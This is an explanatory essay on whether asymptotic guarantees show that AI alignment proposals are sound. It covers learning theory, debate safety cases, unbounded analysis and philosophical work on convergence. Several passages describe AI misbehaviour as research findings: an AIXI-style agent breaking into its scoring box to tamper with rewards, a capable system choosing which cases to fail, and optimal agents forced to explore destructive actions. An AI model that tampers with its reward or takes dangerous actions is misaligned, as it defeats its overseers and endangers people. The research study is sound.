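# Do asymptotic guarantees show whether an AI alignment proposal is sound?

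## What an asymptotic guarantee promises and what it leaves open

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of its evidence comes from experiments on existing models, but some researchers also prove theorems about training methods. Many of these theorems are asymptotic guarantees, which describe how a method would behave as data, computing power or training increases without limit. Some researchers treat good behavior in the limit as a minimum standard and argue that a method that fails even there has a fundamental flaw. Others object that real systems never reach the limit and can cause harm long before they get close to it, so a proof about the limit may do little more than make a weak proposal look sound.

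A May 2025 research plan from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a process with "enough resources" will meet some specification. Its examples of resources are the quality of human data, training time and the capacity of the neural network. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), also from the institute, uses the term a little more loosely, for any argument that high performance during training implies approximate alignment. The research agenda is small. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of technical AI safety research, lists four papers under asymptotic guarantees. The underlying idea is much older. Statisticians have studied consistency, the property of an estimator that it converges to the true value as data grow without bound, since R. A. Fisher's work in the 1920s.

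### The logical form

The word "enough" does most of the work in the definition. Written out, the guarantee has this form:

∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀n ≥ N: error(n) ≤ ε

An asymptotic guarantee means that for every error tolerance ε, there is some amount N of a resource, such as training examples, beyond which the error stays within ε. The theorem establishes that N exists but does not give its value. N could be a thousand, or it could be larger than the number of atoms in the visible universe. It also does not limit the error before N is reached. A method that gets every case wrong until its trillionth example, and every case right from then on, satisfies the guarantee.

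Guarantees in machine learning also allow for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines a learning rule as consistent if, for every tolerance ε, every failure probability δ and every source of data, there is a sample size beyond which the rule comes within ε of the best available predictor with probability at least 1 − δ. That sample size may depend on the source of the data, which the learner does not know, so a developer who knows only that a rule is consistent cannot work out in advance how many examples to collect.

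The order of the quantifiers matters here. The textbook's Memorize algorithm stores its training examples. Given a stored input, it returns the most common label for that input; given any other input, it returns a fixed default. It never generalises, yet on any countable set of inputs it is consistent for every source of data, because a large enough sample will contain nearly all the inputs that come up with any frequency. A "no free lunch" theorem shows that for any algorithm and any sample size, there is a source of data on which the algorithm will probably do badly. This is compatible with Memorize's consistency because the theorem fixes the sample size before the source is chosen, whereas consistency fixes the source first and lets the sample grow until it is large enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that consistency is a very weak requirement, which seems right given that Memorize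 meets it without generalising.

### Which resource grows

Alignment proofs send at least four different things to infinity, and a result about one of them is silent about the rest.

In statistics, the resource that grows without limit is usually data. An example in the textbook shows how little a result about data implies about compute. Suppose a learner must find the best predictor among all C++ programs whose description takes at most 1,000 bits. The number of examples it needs is (1000 + log(2/δ))/ε². For an error margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about ten million, a modest dataset. But the obvious way to use the data is to try every program, which is physically impossible because there are 2^1000 of them, or roughly 10^301.

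Other proofs hold the data fixed and let compute grow. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing a given dataset. The predictor approaches that posterior as compute grows. They acknowledge that the posterior itself can still be wrong if the dataset is too limited or the starting assumptions are bad, and more compute will not correct it.

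A third family of proofs concerns training to equilibrium. In debate, where two AI systems are trained by arguing before a human judge, equilibrium is the point at which neither debater could do better by changing its policy. According to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, such guarantees hold only if training sufficiently converges, which has to be established separately. For instance, a debater might avoid trying certain winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them.

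An asymptotic guarantee also leaves open how good the human judgement is. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to average out over training, but systematic mistakes, such as being swayed by emotional appeals, do not. Ten times as many judgements from the same judge would only teach the system those mistakes more reliably. If a proof assumes a good judge, the evidence that judges are good has to come from outside the proof.

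### Consistency, rates, finite-sample bounds and regret

People discussing guarantees tend to confuse four kinds of statement. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers contain a factual error, and checks a random sample of n answers.

Consistency means that the share in the sample approaches the true share as the sample size n grows. A convergence rate describes how fast. Here the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a sample four times as large halves it. A finite-sample bound holds at a stated sample size, so it is the only one of the three that the developer can use to decide when to stop sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, log(2/δ)/(2ε²) answers are enough to keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To be within one percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence, 18,445 answers are enough, whatever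 the true share is.

Regret is the total value that a system loses while it acts and learns, up to a given time, compared with the best policy. Suppose the chatbot chooses between two styles of answer, learns from feedback, and loses one unit whenever it picks the worse style. If its regret after T answers is at most √T, it may have lost 100 units after 10,000 answers and 1,000 units after a million. The average loss per answer would then fall from 0.01 to 0.001 units while the total kept rising. Buhl and colleagues use a bound of this form for a system that its developer keeps retraining during use. The bound is on the order of ρk√T, where ρ is the most that any single decision can lose and k is the delay before retraining. It is reassuring when ρ is small, but it limits only the total loss, and UK AISI points out that single errors can still occur.

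Two methods can both be consistent, meaning that their error goes to zero as the number of examples n grows, and still need vastly different amounts of data. Suppose one has error 1/√n and the other has error 1/ln n. To reach an error of 1%, the first needs 10,000 examples and the second needs e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. The second method's error is still nearly 11% after 10,000 examples and 3.6% after a trillion. Reaching 0.5% takes 40,000 examples with the first method and about 7 × 10^86 with the second.

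The logarithmic method is an invented example, but convergence can be that slow, or slower. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies noise-free classification, where the learner must pick out a rule from a known class of rules. It proves that, apart from a few trivial classes, the best achievable error falls either exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. In an arbitrarily slow class, a learner can be guaranteed to converge without any guarantee of how fast. For any learning algorithm and any rate, even 1/ln n or slower, there is a source of data on which the algorithm's error is at least of that order for infinitely many sample sizes.

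Even a fast rate can mislead, because the constants may depend on the unknown source of the data. An exponential rate in the sense of Bousquet and colleagues means an error of at most C·e^(−cn) after n examples, where C and c can differ from one source to the next. With C = 1 and c equal to one billionth, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% takes 4.6 billion examples. Learning theory has a stronger type of result, the PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, in which the same number of examples is enough for every source, so a developer can know it beforehand. Such a bound requires a restricted class of predictors, and if nothing in the class fits the problem well, the predictor will be poor even though the bound holds.

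This usually matters little, because a developer can train a merely consistent method, test it on examples held back from training, and measure the error, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend. That option is only partly available for the systems that most worry alignment researchers. Testing requires someone who knows the right answers, and Buhl and colleagues turn to debate because humans may be unable to check the work of a system more capable than they are. The N that the guarantee leaves unspecified is then hard to find by measurement as well as by proof.

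*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper on mathematical safety guarantees for AI, ranks verification methods on a scale from 0 to 10. At levels 6 and 7, a testing process would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much it has covered after a finite time, and level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. The paper reserves "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above, so a purely asymptotic result falls just below the threshold.

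Some failures may also remain in the limit. If debate can be made to work, UK AISI expects it to guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, with ε small but above zero. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random. A sufficiently advanced system might instead choose which cases to fail on, and a failure rate of one in a thousand is much more serious if the failures come in the cases that matter most.

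### The negative use and the positive use

People draw two inferences from limit results, and they run in opposite directions.

The negative use is to infer that a method is flawed if it would fail even with unlimited data and compute, since adding more of either would not repair it. The LessWrong post *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) uses this reasoning to find the hard parts of a problem. It counts subproblems that more data and compute would solve as easy, because both are growing quickly, and the rest as hard. Learning human preferences from behaviour may be one of the hard subproblems. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, most sources of data do not determine a unique reward function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) even with infinite data.

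One use of an asymptotic guarantee is to argue that a method is a sound way to build a real system safely, because it provably reaches the right behaviour with enough resources.

The negative use assumes that if a method works at realistic scale, it works in the limit. The positive use assumes the converse, that if a method works in the limit, it works at realistic scale. A conditional doesn't imply its converse, so a researcher can accept either assumption and reject the other without contradiction.

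Each premise also has its own counterexamples. The logarithmic method above counts against the positive use, because it succeeds in the limit but is useless at any scale anyone could reach. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe an even easier way to get an asymptotic guarantee. Their method runs a learner that already has a computable bound on its own error, and switches to Memorize if the bound is too large. On a countable set of inputs, the combination is consistent for every source of data, but the change doesn't help the learner generalise from a realistic sample.

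Rejecting a method because it fails in the limit is harder to justify when the method has a small permanent error, say 0.5%. Such a method is inconsistent, since no amount of data will bring its error to zero. Yet it has a lower error than the square-root method on any sample below 40,000, and a lower error than the logarithmic method on any sample that could exist. It fails in the limit if the specification requires the error to vanish, but not if the specification allows an error of 1%. Other methods pass for a while and then fail even a lenient standard. A familiar example is overoptimisation, in which training pushes a proxy measure so hard that the thing it stood for gets worse. A developer who had stopped training earlier would have had an acceptable system.

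Three views of asymptotic guarantees follow from these choices. Those who treat the limit as a test accept the negative use and can stay agnostic about the positive one, since they take a proof of success in the limit to mean only that a proposal has met the minimum requirement. Those who regard limit theorems as false comfort attack the positive use because the theorems don't cover the period in which people rely on the system. Bengio and colleagues take that worry seriously about their own limit result, since training might produce dangerous predictors before it reaches a safe one. UK AISI takes an intermediate view. It wants the proofs, together with separate evidence that training converges, as one part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given use.

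## The case for asking whether a proposal works with unlimited data and compute

People use the limit as a test to separate two kinds of difficulty, not because they expect anyone ever to have unlimited data or compute. Some problems are hard only because the known solution takes too much compute to run, while others have no known solution even with unlimited compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this case in *Unbounded analysis*, whose title is his term for working out what a program would do with more computing power than could physically exist. His main example is chess.

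### Chess before and after Shannon

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. Poe reasoned that Charles Babbage's calculating machine could do arithmetic because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he thought, no move follows necessarily from the last and the opponent is free to choose, so a machine whose gears can only turn in determined ways could not play.

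In 1950 Claude Shannon published a method for playing perfect chess. A program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play has ended. Then it works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The rest are draws. The list is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program works out an answer to every possible reply, so the opponent's freedom, which had seemed decisive to Poe, is no obstacle.

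No computer could finish the search. If a player has 30 legal moves on average and a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, there are 30^80 possible games, or about 10^118. A machine that checked a billion billion games a second would need roughly 10^100 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Shannon went on to methods that needed less computation, such as counting the pieces on each side and searching only part of the tree. Programmers needed several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. One was alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move.

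Yudkowsky concludes that Shannon knew what a chess program had to compute and needed a more efficient way to compute it, whereas Poe did not know what it had to compute, and better gears would not have helped him work it out. He thinks the difference most likely came from the work of Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others on the nature of computation. In his view, anyone who cannot state a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about what the task involves. He thinks people working on alignment are in Poe's position, because nobody can write a program that would be a "nice AI" even on an impossibly large computer.

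Researchers can apply this test at a whiteboard by trying to write the program. Yudkowsky imagines a theorist who thinks a chess program should pick the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and has a symbol for that quantity. The theorist can write code that displays the board and accepts the user's moves, but gets stuck on the function that returns the goodness of a move. Since the exercise assumes unlimited computing power, the theorist must be stuck because they don't know what the function should compute.

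### The ideal predictor and the ideal agent

For some tasks, researchers can already write the unbounded program. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ) and discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far. It then averages the remaining programs' predictions by weight. Suppose only two programs are left, a 100-bit program that predicts a 1 and a 103-bit program that predicts a 0. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. In reality there are infinitely many programs, and no physical computer could carry out the method exactly.

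Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this from prediction to action. For each plan, AIXI calculates the reward that every surviving program predicts, takes the weighted average, and carries out the plan with the highest average. In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2015) uses such a brute-force agent to show what unlimited computing power does and does not solve. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the agent's answers. The agent would become very good at answering, so in this sense researchers know how to solve computer vision by brute force.

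If the box can be opened, the same agent would probably break in and make the mechanism always give the top score. Suppose honest answers earn 7 points per round, while tampering earns nothing for 20 rounds and then 10 points in every later round. Over 100 rounds, honesty earns 700 points and tampering 800, and tampering earns more in any run longer than 66 rounds. More computing power doesn't help, because a perfect planner would always discover this, while a weak one might never do so. Yudkowsky calls AIXI a watershed for alignment theory because Hutter had specified it completely. When critics pointed out that it would try to seize its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

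Soares also describes a task for which he knew of no brute-force solution. The goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, using a computer the size of Jupiter. AIXI's hypotheses are opaque programs. The agent can run one to see what observations and rewards it predicts, but it can't look inside to find the carbon atoms. Running the programs is enough when the reward arrives as a number, but to count diamonds the agent would have to locate "carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms" in its own model of the world, and keep track of that concept after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI chose to work on problems of this type, which nobody could yet solve even by brute force.

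Soares accepts that neural network researchers could probably have made a lot of progress without any formal understanding of probability, so he does not conclude from the chess story that people cannot build what they cannot specify in principle. But he expects that the researchers would have had more trouble making their systems highly reliable, because they could not have stated the conditions under which their methods work and fail. This makes the argument more plausible but narrower. It applies best to systems that people cannot safely improve by trial and error, and Soares thinks AI more capable than humans is one of them.

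### From unlimited resources to a list of hard problems

In a 2020 post, John Wentworth turns this way of thinking into a rule for choosing research problems. He gives the example of a road trip from New York to Los Angeles. The driver of a petrol car can plan fuel stops later because filling stations are everywhere, but the driver of an electric car may have to plan the route around charging points. In general, the hardest subproblems do the most to determine what a solution looks like, so it makes sense to find them first.

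Wentworth argues that if data and compute are plentiful, prediction is easy, because researchers basically know how to get the best possible predictions from a dataset. They can use Bayesian updating on a detailed physical model or approximate Solomonoff induction. He thinks everyday machine learning supports this. The hard part is turning a client's problem into a prediction problem and collecting the necessary data, after which data scientists can try algorithms until one works. He therefore suggests imagining that an AI system already has an ideal predictor as its model of the world, and asking what would still go wrong. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, called the argument "eminently sensible".

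"Easy" has an unusual meaning here, though. Playing perfect chess was easy in this sense from 1950, but a practical program that could beat the world champion took another 47 years. The rule can show where a basic idea is missing, but it gives little indication of how long the remaining work will take. Also, if collecting the right data is one of the hard parts, the rule can assume an unlimited supply only of the kinds of data that are already plentiful. Some alignment proposals most need correct human judgements of work that humans cannot reliably check, and these are not plentiful.

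### The relaxation argument

In a comment under his post, Wentworth gives the logic behind the rule. He calls it problem relaxation, which means removing a constraint from a problem so that every solution of the original still solves the new version. Let S(r) be the set of methods that meet a specification using at most r units of data and compute, and let S(∞) be the set that meet it when there is no limit. Then:

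S(r) ⊆ S(∞) for every r

Any method that works with limited data and compute is also available when both are unlimited. If no solution exists even with unlimited data and compute, then no practical solution exists. This is why Wentworth says a relaxed problem can never be harder than the original.

The inclusion depends on nobody having to use the extra resources. When a commenter suggested in 2015 that huge amounts of computing power might make alignment harder, Soares replied that you can always just not use it. With that premise, the argument is valid for any specification and any resource.

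The argument's conclusion is strongest when someone has proved that S(∞) is empty. The finding that even infinite amounts of some kinds of data cannot single out a reward function comes close to such a proof for methods that rely on that data alone. More often, researchers only know that nobody has found a member of S(∞). Any practical solution would also be a member, so nobody has found a practical solution either. But someone might find one tomorrow without having thought about the unbounded version. Wentworth allows for this by saying only that a problem is a good candidate for being hard if nobody knows a solution even with infinite data and compute.

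The inclusion is about problems, but people often apply the limit test to particular proposals. The agent with the scoring box answers questions honestly with a small budget and tampers with a large one. S(∞) includes the instruction "run this agent with a small budget and then stop", because someone with a larger budget could still follow it, but excludes "run this agent with everything available", because the agent would then tamper. So whether a proposal passes can depend on whether it includes a rule for when to stop, and set inclusion alone cannot justify rejecting a method just because it fails when run without limit.

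To support that step, Yudkowsky suggests that as agents become more capable, their behaviour may sometimes move closer to the ideal and further from the quirks of a particular algorithm. Early chess programs made odd moves that reflected how they worked, whereas modern ones, to a human observer, simply make good moves. If AI systems in general develop this way, an idealised agent is a rough forecast of what a very capable one would do, and a proposal that fails for the idealised agent will get worse as the technology improves. Yudkowsky hedges the claim, and one example from a game with fixed rules cannot establish it for systems that act in the world.

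Another commenter, John Maxwell, pointed out that some failures might appear only with unlimited data and compute. His example was the "malign universal prior", a hypothesised problem with Solomonoff induction. Wentworth agreed that a failure in one idealised algorithm doesn't show that a problem is hard. The relaxed problem allows researchers to use Solomonoff induction but doesn't require it. If they can avoid the failure by choosing a different algorithm, the problem is easy with unlimited resources, just as it is with limited ones. AIXI's tampering therefore shows that its design is unsafe, but not that every design would have the same flaw.

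Donald Hobson, commenting on the same post, values unbounded solutions for a different reason. He thinks efficient, comprehensible algorithms usually tend towards some simple behaviour in the limit. In his view, an infinite algorithm is therefore a good starting point for finding finite approximations, and is often easier to find. For instance, brute-force search is simpler than backpropagation, the method for computing how to adjust a neural network's weights. Hobson's claim is stronger than the relaxation argument, which does not imply that a practical solution will resemble the ideal one. Chess fits his description reasonably well. Like Shannon's ideal program, Deep Blue searched a tree of moves, though it also needed pruning and shortcuts.

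### Whether the assumption points research in the wrong direction

MIRI's work on what it calls highly reliable agent designs relied heavily on this method. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, describe this work as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Commenters on Soares's essay raised several objections in 2015.

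The commenter Jacob Cannell suggested that more computing power might make the problem harder. He wrote that a designer with plenty of it will naturally want the AI to predict far into the future, where there are so many possibilities that defining a goal over all of them becomes almost impossible. Children manage with much less, because they start with a small model of the world and extend their knowledge and values together. When Soares replied that a designer could leave the extra power unused, Cannell explained that he meant the difficulty of thinking of the right algorithm. For example, the best way to simulate an infinite universe might be to compute only what an observer sees, but someone who began with unlimited computing power might never look for that method.

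Kaj Sotala similarly suspected that the diamond problem comes from thinking of intelligence as something like AIXI, which can maintain a single true model of the world at the level of atoms. A real system would switch between coarse and detailed models as needed, and would build the detailed ones to serve goals it had already expressed in coarser terms. Its designers would have to keep the concept of carbon consistent across those models. Sotala expected AI researchers to solve that problem anyway, since any general AI would need a solution.

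These objections don't refute the set inclusion, which concerns the solutions that exist, whether or not people will think of them. They do count against using it to guide research, and even more against Hobson's hope of starting from the infinite algorithm. Soares defended using it as a guide with an example from the history of AI. Builders of expert systems in the 1970s used large collections of improvised rules, and could have concluded that messy problems only have messy solutions. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which gave a principled account of reasoning under uncertainty and replaced a whole class of those rules. Cannell answered that graphical models had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally displaced expert systems in most others.

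Cannell predicted more accurately how capable AI would develop, since large neural networks trained on data now dominate the field. Their success weakens the idea that engineers need an ideal solution before they can build a working one. It does less to weaken the case for using the method in alignment, because a network can learn what diamonds are without its developers knowing how to make it pursue diamonds reliably. Sotala's suggestion that ordinary AI research would solve the problem applies better to learning the concept than to making a network pursue it.

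Another comment under the essay describes a case where the premise about unused resources may fail. If two agents both have unbounded computing power, the commenter argued, neither can fully reason about the other, and theorists run into paradoxes created by the assumption itself. One agent can choose not to use its own computing power, but it cannot make the other do the same. A problem is therefore a true relaxation only if the extra resources go solely to the side trying to solve it. Yudkowsky's account of the known unbounded solution for reward-maximising agents follows this rule, since the environment does not get unlimited computing power.

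### How an unbounded analysis can go wrong

One of several pitfalls that Yudkowsky himself lists is simplifying away the confusing part of the problem. His example is the tiling agents problem, which asks how an AI system could approve a successor that keeps its goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and see what happens. But an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so each successor would be weaker than the last, while an AI that improves itself needs each successor to be stronger. Assuming exact simulation therefore removes the actual question, which is how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict in detail. Yudkowsky regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign, and his remedy is to make whatever was left out an explicit requirement and try again.

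A second pitfall is hiding the confusion in an undefined quantity. AIXI assumes a perfect barrier between the agent and its environment, crossed only by observations and actions, but a real agent could drop an anvil on its own head. To handle this, a theorist might add a term to the formula for "the expected utility of everything that changes or destroys the agent's hardware". The formula would look complete, but it would no longer be an unbounded solution, because nobody can write the code that computes the new term. The chess theorist's "ideal goodness" has the same flaw, which is harder to spot here because the rest of the formula is precise.

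The third pitfall is that nobody can run the program. An engineer who misunderstands a practical algorithm will often find out when it crashes or gives absurd answers. An error in an unbounded analysis can go undetected until another person notices it in the argument. Researchers worked on tiling agents entirely on paper for about nine years before anyone tried to build a running model. Yudkowsky accepts this drawback because some of the behaviour he wants to study, such as an AI reasoning freely about changes to its own code, was far beyond the algorithms available when he wrote. The problem is smaller when a runnable system shows the same behaviour, because researchers can then check the analysis against it.

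## The case that limit results are silent about the period in which harm is done

A theorem about the limit can be correct and still place no restriction on how a system behaves while people are using it, because a method that converges will still converge if its first N outputs are replaced with anything at all. If the original method stays within ε of the right answer from step M onwards, the altered method does so from step M or step N, whichever is later.

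An asymptotic guarantee allows the period before convergence to be any finite length. A medical chatbot could give dangerous advice in its first trillion conversations, then switch to a convergent method, and still satisfy the guarantee. At a billion conversations a day, the dangerous advice would continue for nearly three years.

For a system that acts in the world, the argument needs an extra step, because early actions change the situation the system faces later. Suppose an agent is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment that a computer program could simulate. Suppose it takes arbitrary actions for N steps, then restarts with its memory wiped. A program could simulate what happens from that point on, whatever state the world is in, so the guarantee also covers the restarted agent, provided it discounts future rewards at a constant rate. But "best possible"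 now means the best that any agent could do from the position those N steps created. If they burned down the laboratory, the restarted agent can meet the guarantee by approaching the best performance still possible after the fire.

### Reichenbach, Carnap and the short run

Philosophers had this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Convergence to the Truth*, Lin (2024) traces the idea of judging methods by where they end up to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in the late 19th century defended induction as a method that "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". In 1938 Hans Reichenbach similarly defended the rule that if m of the first n observations have some property, we should estimate its long-run frequency as m/n. By the definition of a limit, these estimates converge to the long-run frequency if one exists, and if none exists, no other method could find it. Reichenbach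 concluded that following the rule will succeed if success is possible at all.

Infinitely many other rules also converge. One of them adds 1,000/n to the observed frequency and caps the result at 1. If 30% of the balls drawn from an urn are red, this rule estimates 100% after 1,000 draws, 40% after 10,000 and 30.1% after a million. Reichenbach's argument supports it just as well as it supports the sensible rule. Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that even correct norms for the long run don't help, because people need norms for the short run. His own account of induction did not refer to the long run. As Lin explains in another 2024 paper, on the Carnapian view an inference is good if its conclusion is true in a high proportion of the possible worlds where its premises are true.

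In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), Wesley Salmon tried to rescue Reichenbach's rule by ruling out its rivals on other grounds. He argued that the alternatives lead to contradictions once two further conditions are in place. The first is that estimates for a complete set of categories must be non-negative and add up to 1. The rule above violates this condition, since after 10,000 draws it would estimate 40% red and 80% not red. The second is that redescribing the evidence must not change the estimate. This condition is violated by a rule that averages the observed frequency with an equal share for each category, giving the equal share less weight as draws accumulate. If the two have the same weight after ten draws, three of which were red, the estimate for red is 40% with the categories "red" and "not red", but about 32% with "red", "blue" and "green".

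Unlike convergence, these conditions restrict what a rule may do after ten draws. Salmon therefore conceded part of Carnap's point, and he also had to restrict which predicates the rule could use. Nearly thirty years later, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* (1991), he acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers. Most of those who addressed the problem of justifying induction thought it was a pseudo-problem, though Salmon still disagreed.

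A better reply came from formal learning theory, which studies what different methods of inquiry can guarantee. Lin's example is a method that observes ravens one at a time to decide whether they are all black, assuming that any counterexample would eventually turn up. Ideally, the method would converge uniformly, meaning that some fixed number n of ravens would be enough for it to be right in every possible world. No method can do this. After n black ravens, a method has the same evidence whether all ravens are black or the next one is white, so it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Pointwise convergence is a weaker standard that, like consistency, lets n differ from world to world. A method meets it by answering "yes" until a non-black raven appears and "no" from then on. Carnap's objection applies here, since a method could also converge pointwise after spending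 years concluding from every black raven that not all ravens are black.

Building on Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s, learning theorists add a second requirement, stability, which means that a method never gives up the true answer once it has reached it. Together with convergence, stability rules out even one perverse inference from only black ravens to "not all are black". Suppose a method makes that inference. If all ravens really are black, convergence requires it to switch to "all are black" at some later point, say after m ravens. If instead the first m ravens are black and the next is white, the method receives the same first m observations and makes the same switch. It then abandons the true answer, "not all are black", which violates stability.

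So a long-run standard can restrict behaviour today if it comes with a condition linking one time to another. The restriction is fairly weak, though, because a method that declines to answer for the first million ravens and then generalises is both convergent and stable. For problems with random samples, no method can achieve stability in this form. Lin cites a substitute from Genin, which requires that the chance of finding the truth never drop too much as the sample grows.

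Another problem is that users may never know whether a method has converged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. It also discusses the hypothesis that all but finitely many swans are white. Every finite record is consistent with this hypothesis, even one of 100 white swans and 50 black ones, because the black swans seen so far may be the only exceptions. A claim that an agent will be unsafe in only finitely many episodes has the same form, so no finite record of disasters or good behaviour could prove or refute it.

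### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent acting in the world may not be able to correct a wrong guess by observing more, as someone guessing about ravens can, because it may have entered a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value. Suppose a method takes 1,000 steps to learn, and at each step it has a 0.1% chance of entering a trap. The chance that it avoids traps throughout is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of entering one before it has finished learning, however good the method is afterwards. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a risk per step of about 0.001%.

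An agent can be certain to fall into a trap eventually even if its risk at each step shrinks towards zero. Suppose an agent that has avoided traps so far enters one at step t with probability 1/(t+1). The risk is 50% at the first step and only 0.1% at step 999. But the chance of having avoided every trap after n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n+1), which equals 1/(n+1) and so approaches zero. If the risk is instead 1/(t+1)², the agent has a 50% chance of avoiding traps for ever. An agent has a chance of permanent escape only if the risks at all steps add up to a finite number, which a proof that the error rate approaches zero does not establish.

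Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trying actions and receiving rewards, excludes traps by assumption. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the field often considers only ergodic environments, where an agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. They compare this with the common assumption that random noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that relies on the bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise has a different shape, but one that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically when the environment isn't ergodic, because it assumes that catastrophes can't happen.

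Without ergodicity, an agent can meet one guarantee and fail another because of a single early mistake. Suppose an agent's first action is to choose between two doors that lock behind it. It will earn 0.9 units per step behind the first door and 0.1 behind the second. If it takes the second door, it loses 0.8 units per step compared with an agent that took the first. Its regret is about 800 units after 1,000 steps and keeps growing in proportion to time, so it violates a regret bound such as √T. But asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to do as well as it can from where it is. The agent behind the second door meets that standard from the next step onwards, because the best policy available to it also earns 0.1 per step.

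### What counts as optimal for a universal agent

The weakness appears even in the theory of idealised agents such as AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) finds fault with every sense in which researchers had called such agents optimal.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. A rival policy that seems better must act differently from the original after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the original policy the maximum reward forever and the rival nothing. The rival therefore does worse in that environment, even if the original policy is to do nothing at all.

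AIXI also has the highest average score across all environments, but the average depends on how much weight each environment gets. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior", a set of weights that gives a high probability to the agent receiving zero reward forever if it departs from a chosen policy. An AIXI agent with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. If the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, the agent gets a third of the bits right, although tossing a coin would get half right on average.

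A limit theorem about the accuracy of an agent's beliefs can hold even if the agent behaves badly for ever. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value while it follows that policy, whatever weights it starts with. The dogmatic agent would therefore learn correctly that its predictions earn a third of the available reward, but it would not learn that other predictions earn more, because it never tries them.

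The best remaining candidate was weak asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's average shortfall from the best available policy to approach zero in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter doubted that this was a good standard, but left open what a good one would be. An agent can meet it by entering a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards may be very low. The standard also requires a lot of exploration. BayesExp, an agent designed to meet it, has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

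### From exploration to destruction

Five years later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that the problem with exploration is unavoidable for agents that meet this kind of standard. Their main theorem is about strong asymptotic optimality. Let V*(t) be the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from the agent's position at time t, and V(t) what the agent's own policy would achieve. Both discount later rewards, and both lie between 0 and 1. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent satisfies, in every computable environment:

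V*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

Leike and Hutter listed this standard as impossible, but a later agent called Inq meets it under geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. It means that no course of action has a value approaching 1, which would require almost maximal rewards for ever. The theorem then reads:

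If the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

An event E is accessible infinitely often if a kind of situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and some fixed, computable plan started in that situation would cause E within k steps with at least some minimum probability ε. Otherwise E "becomes inaccessible". The paper's title refers to the case where E is the agent's own destruction. If the agent is not destroyed, it must at some point lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. For an advanced agent in the real world, that would mean a huge loss of ability, which the paper calls incapacitation. But E can be any event, including a disaster for the people around the agent.

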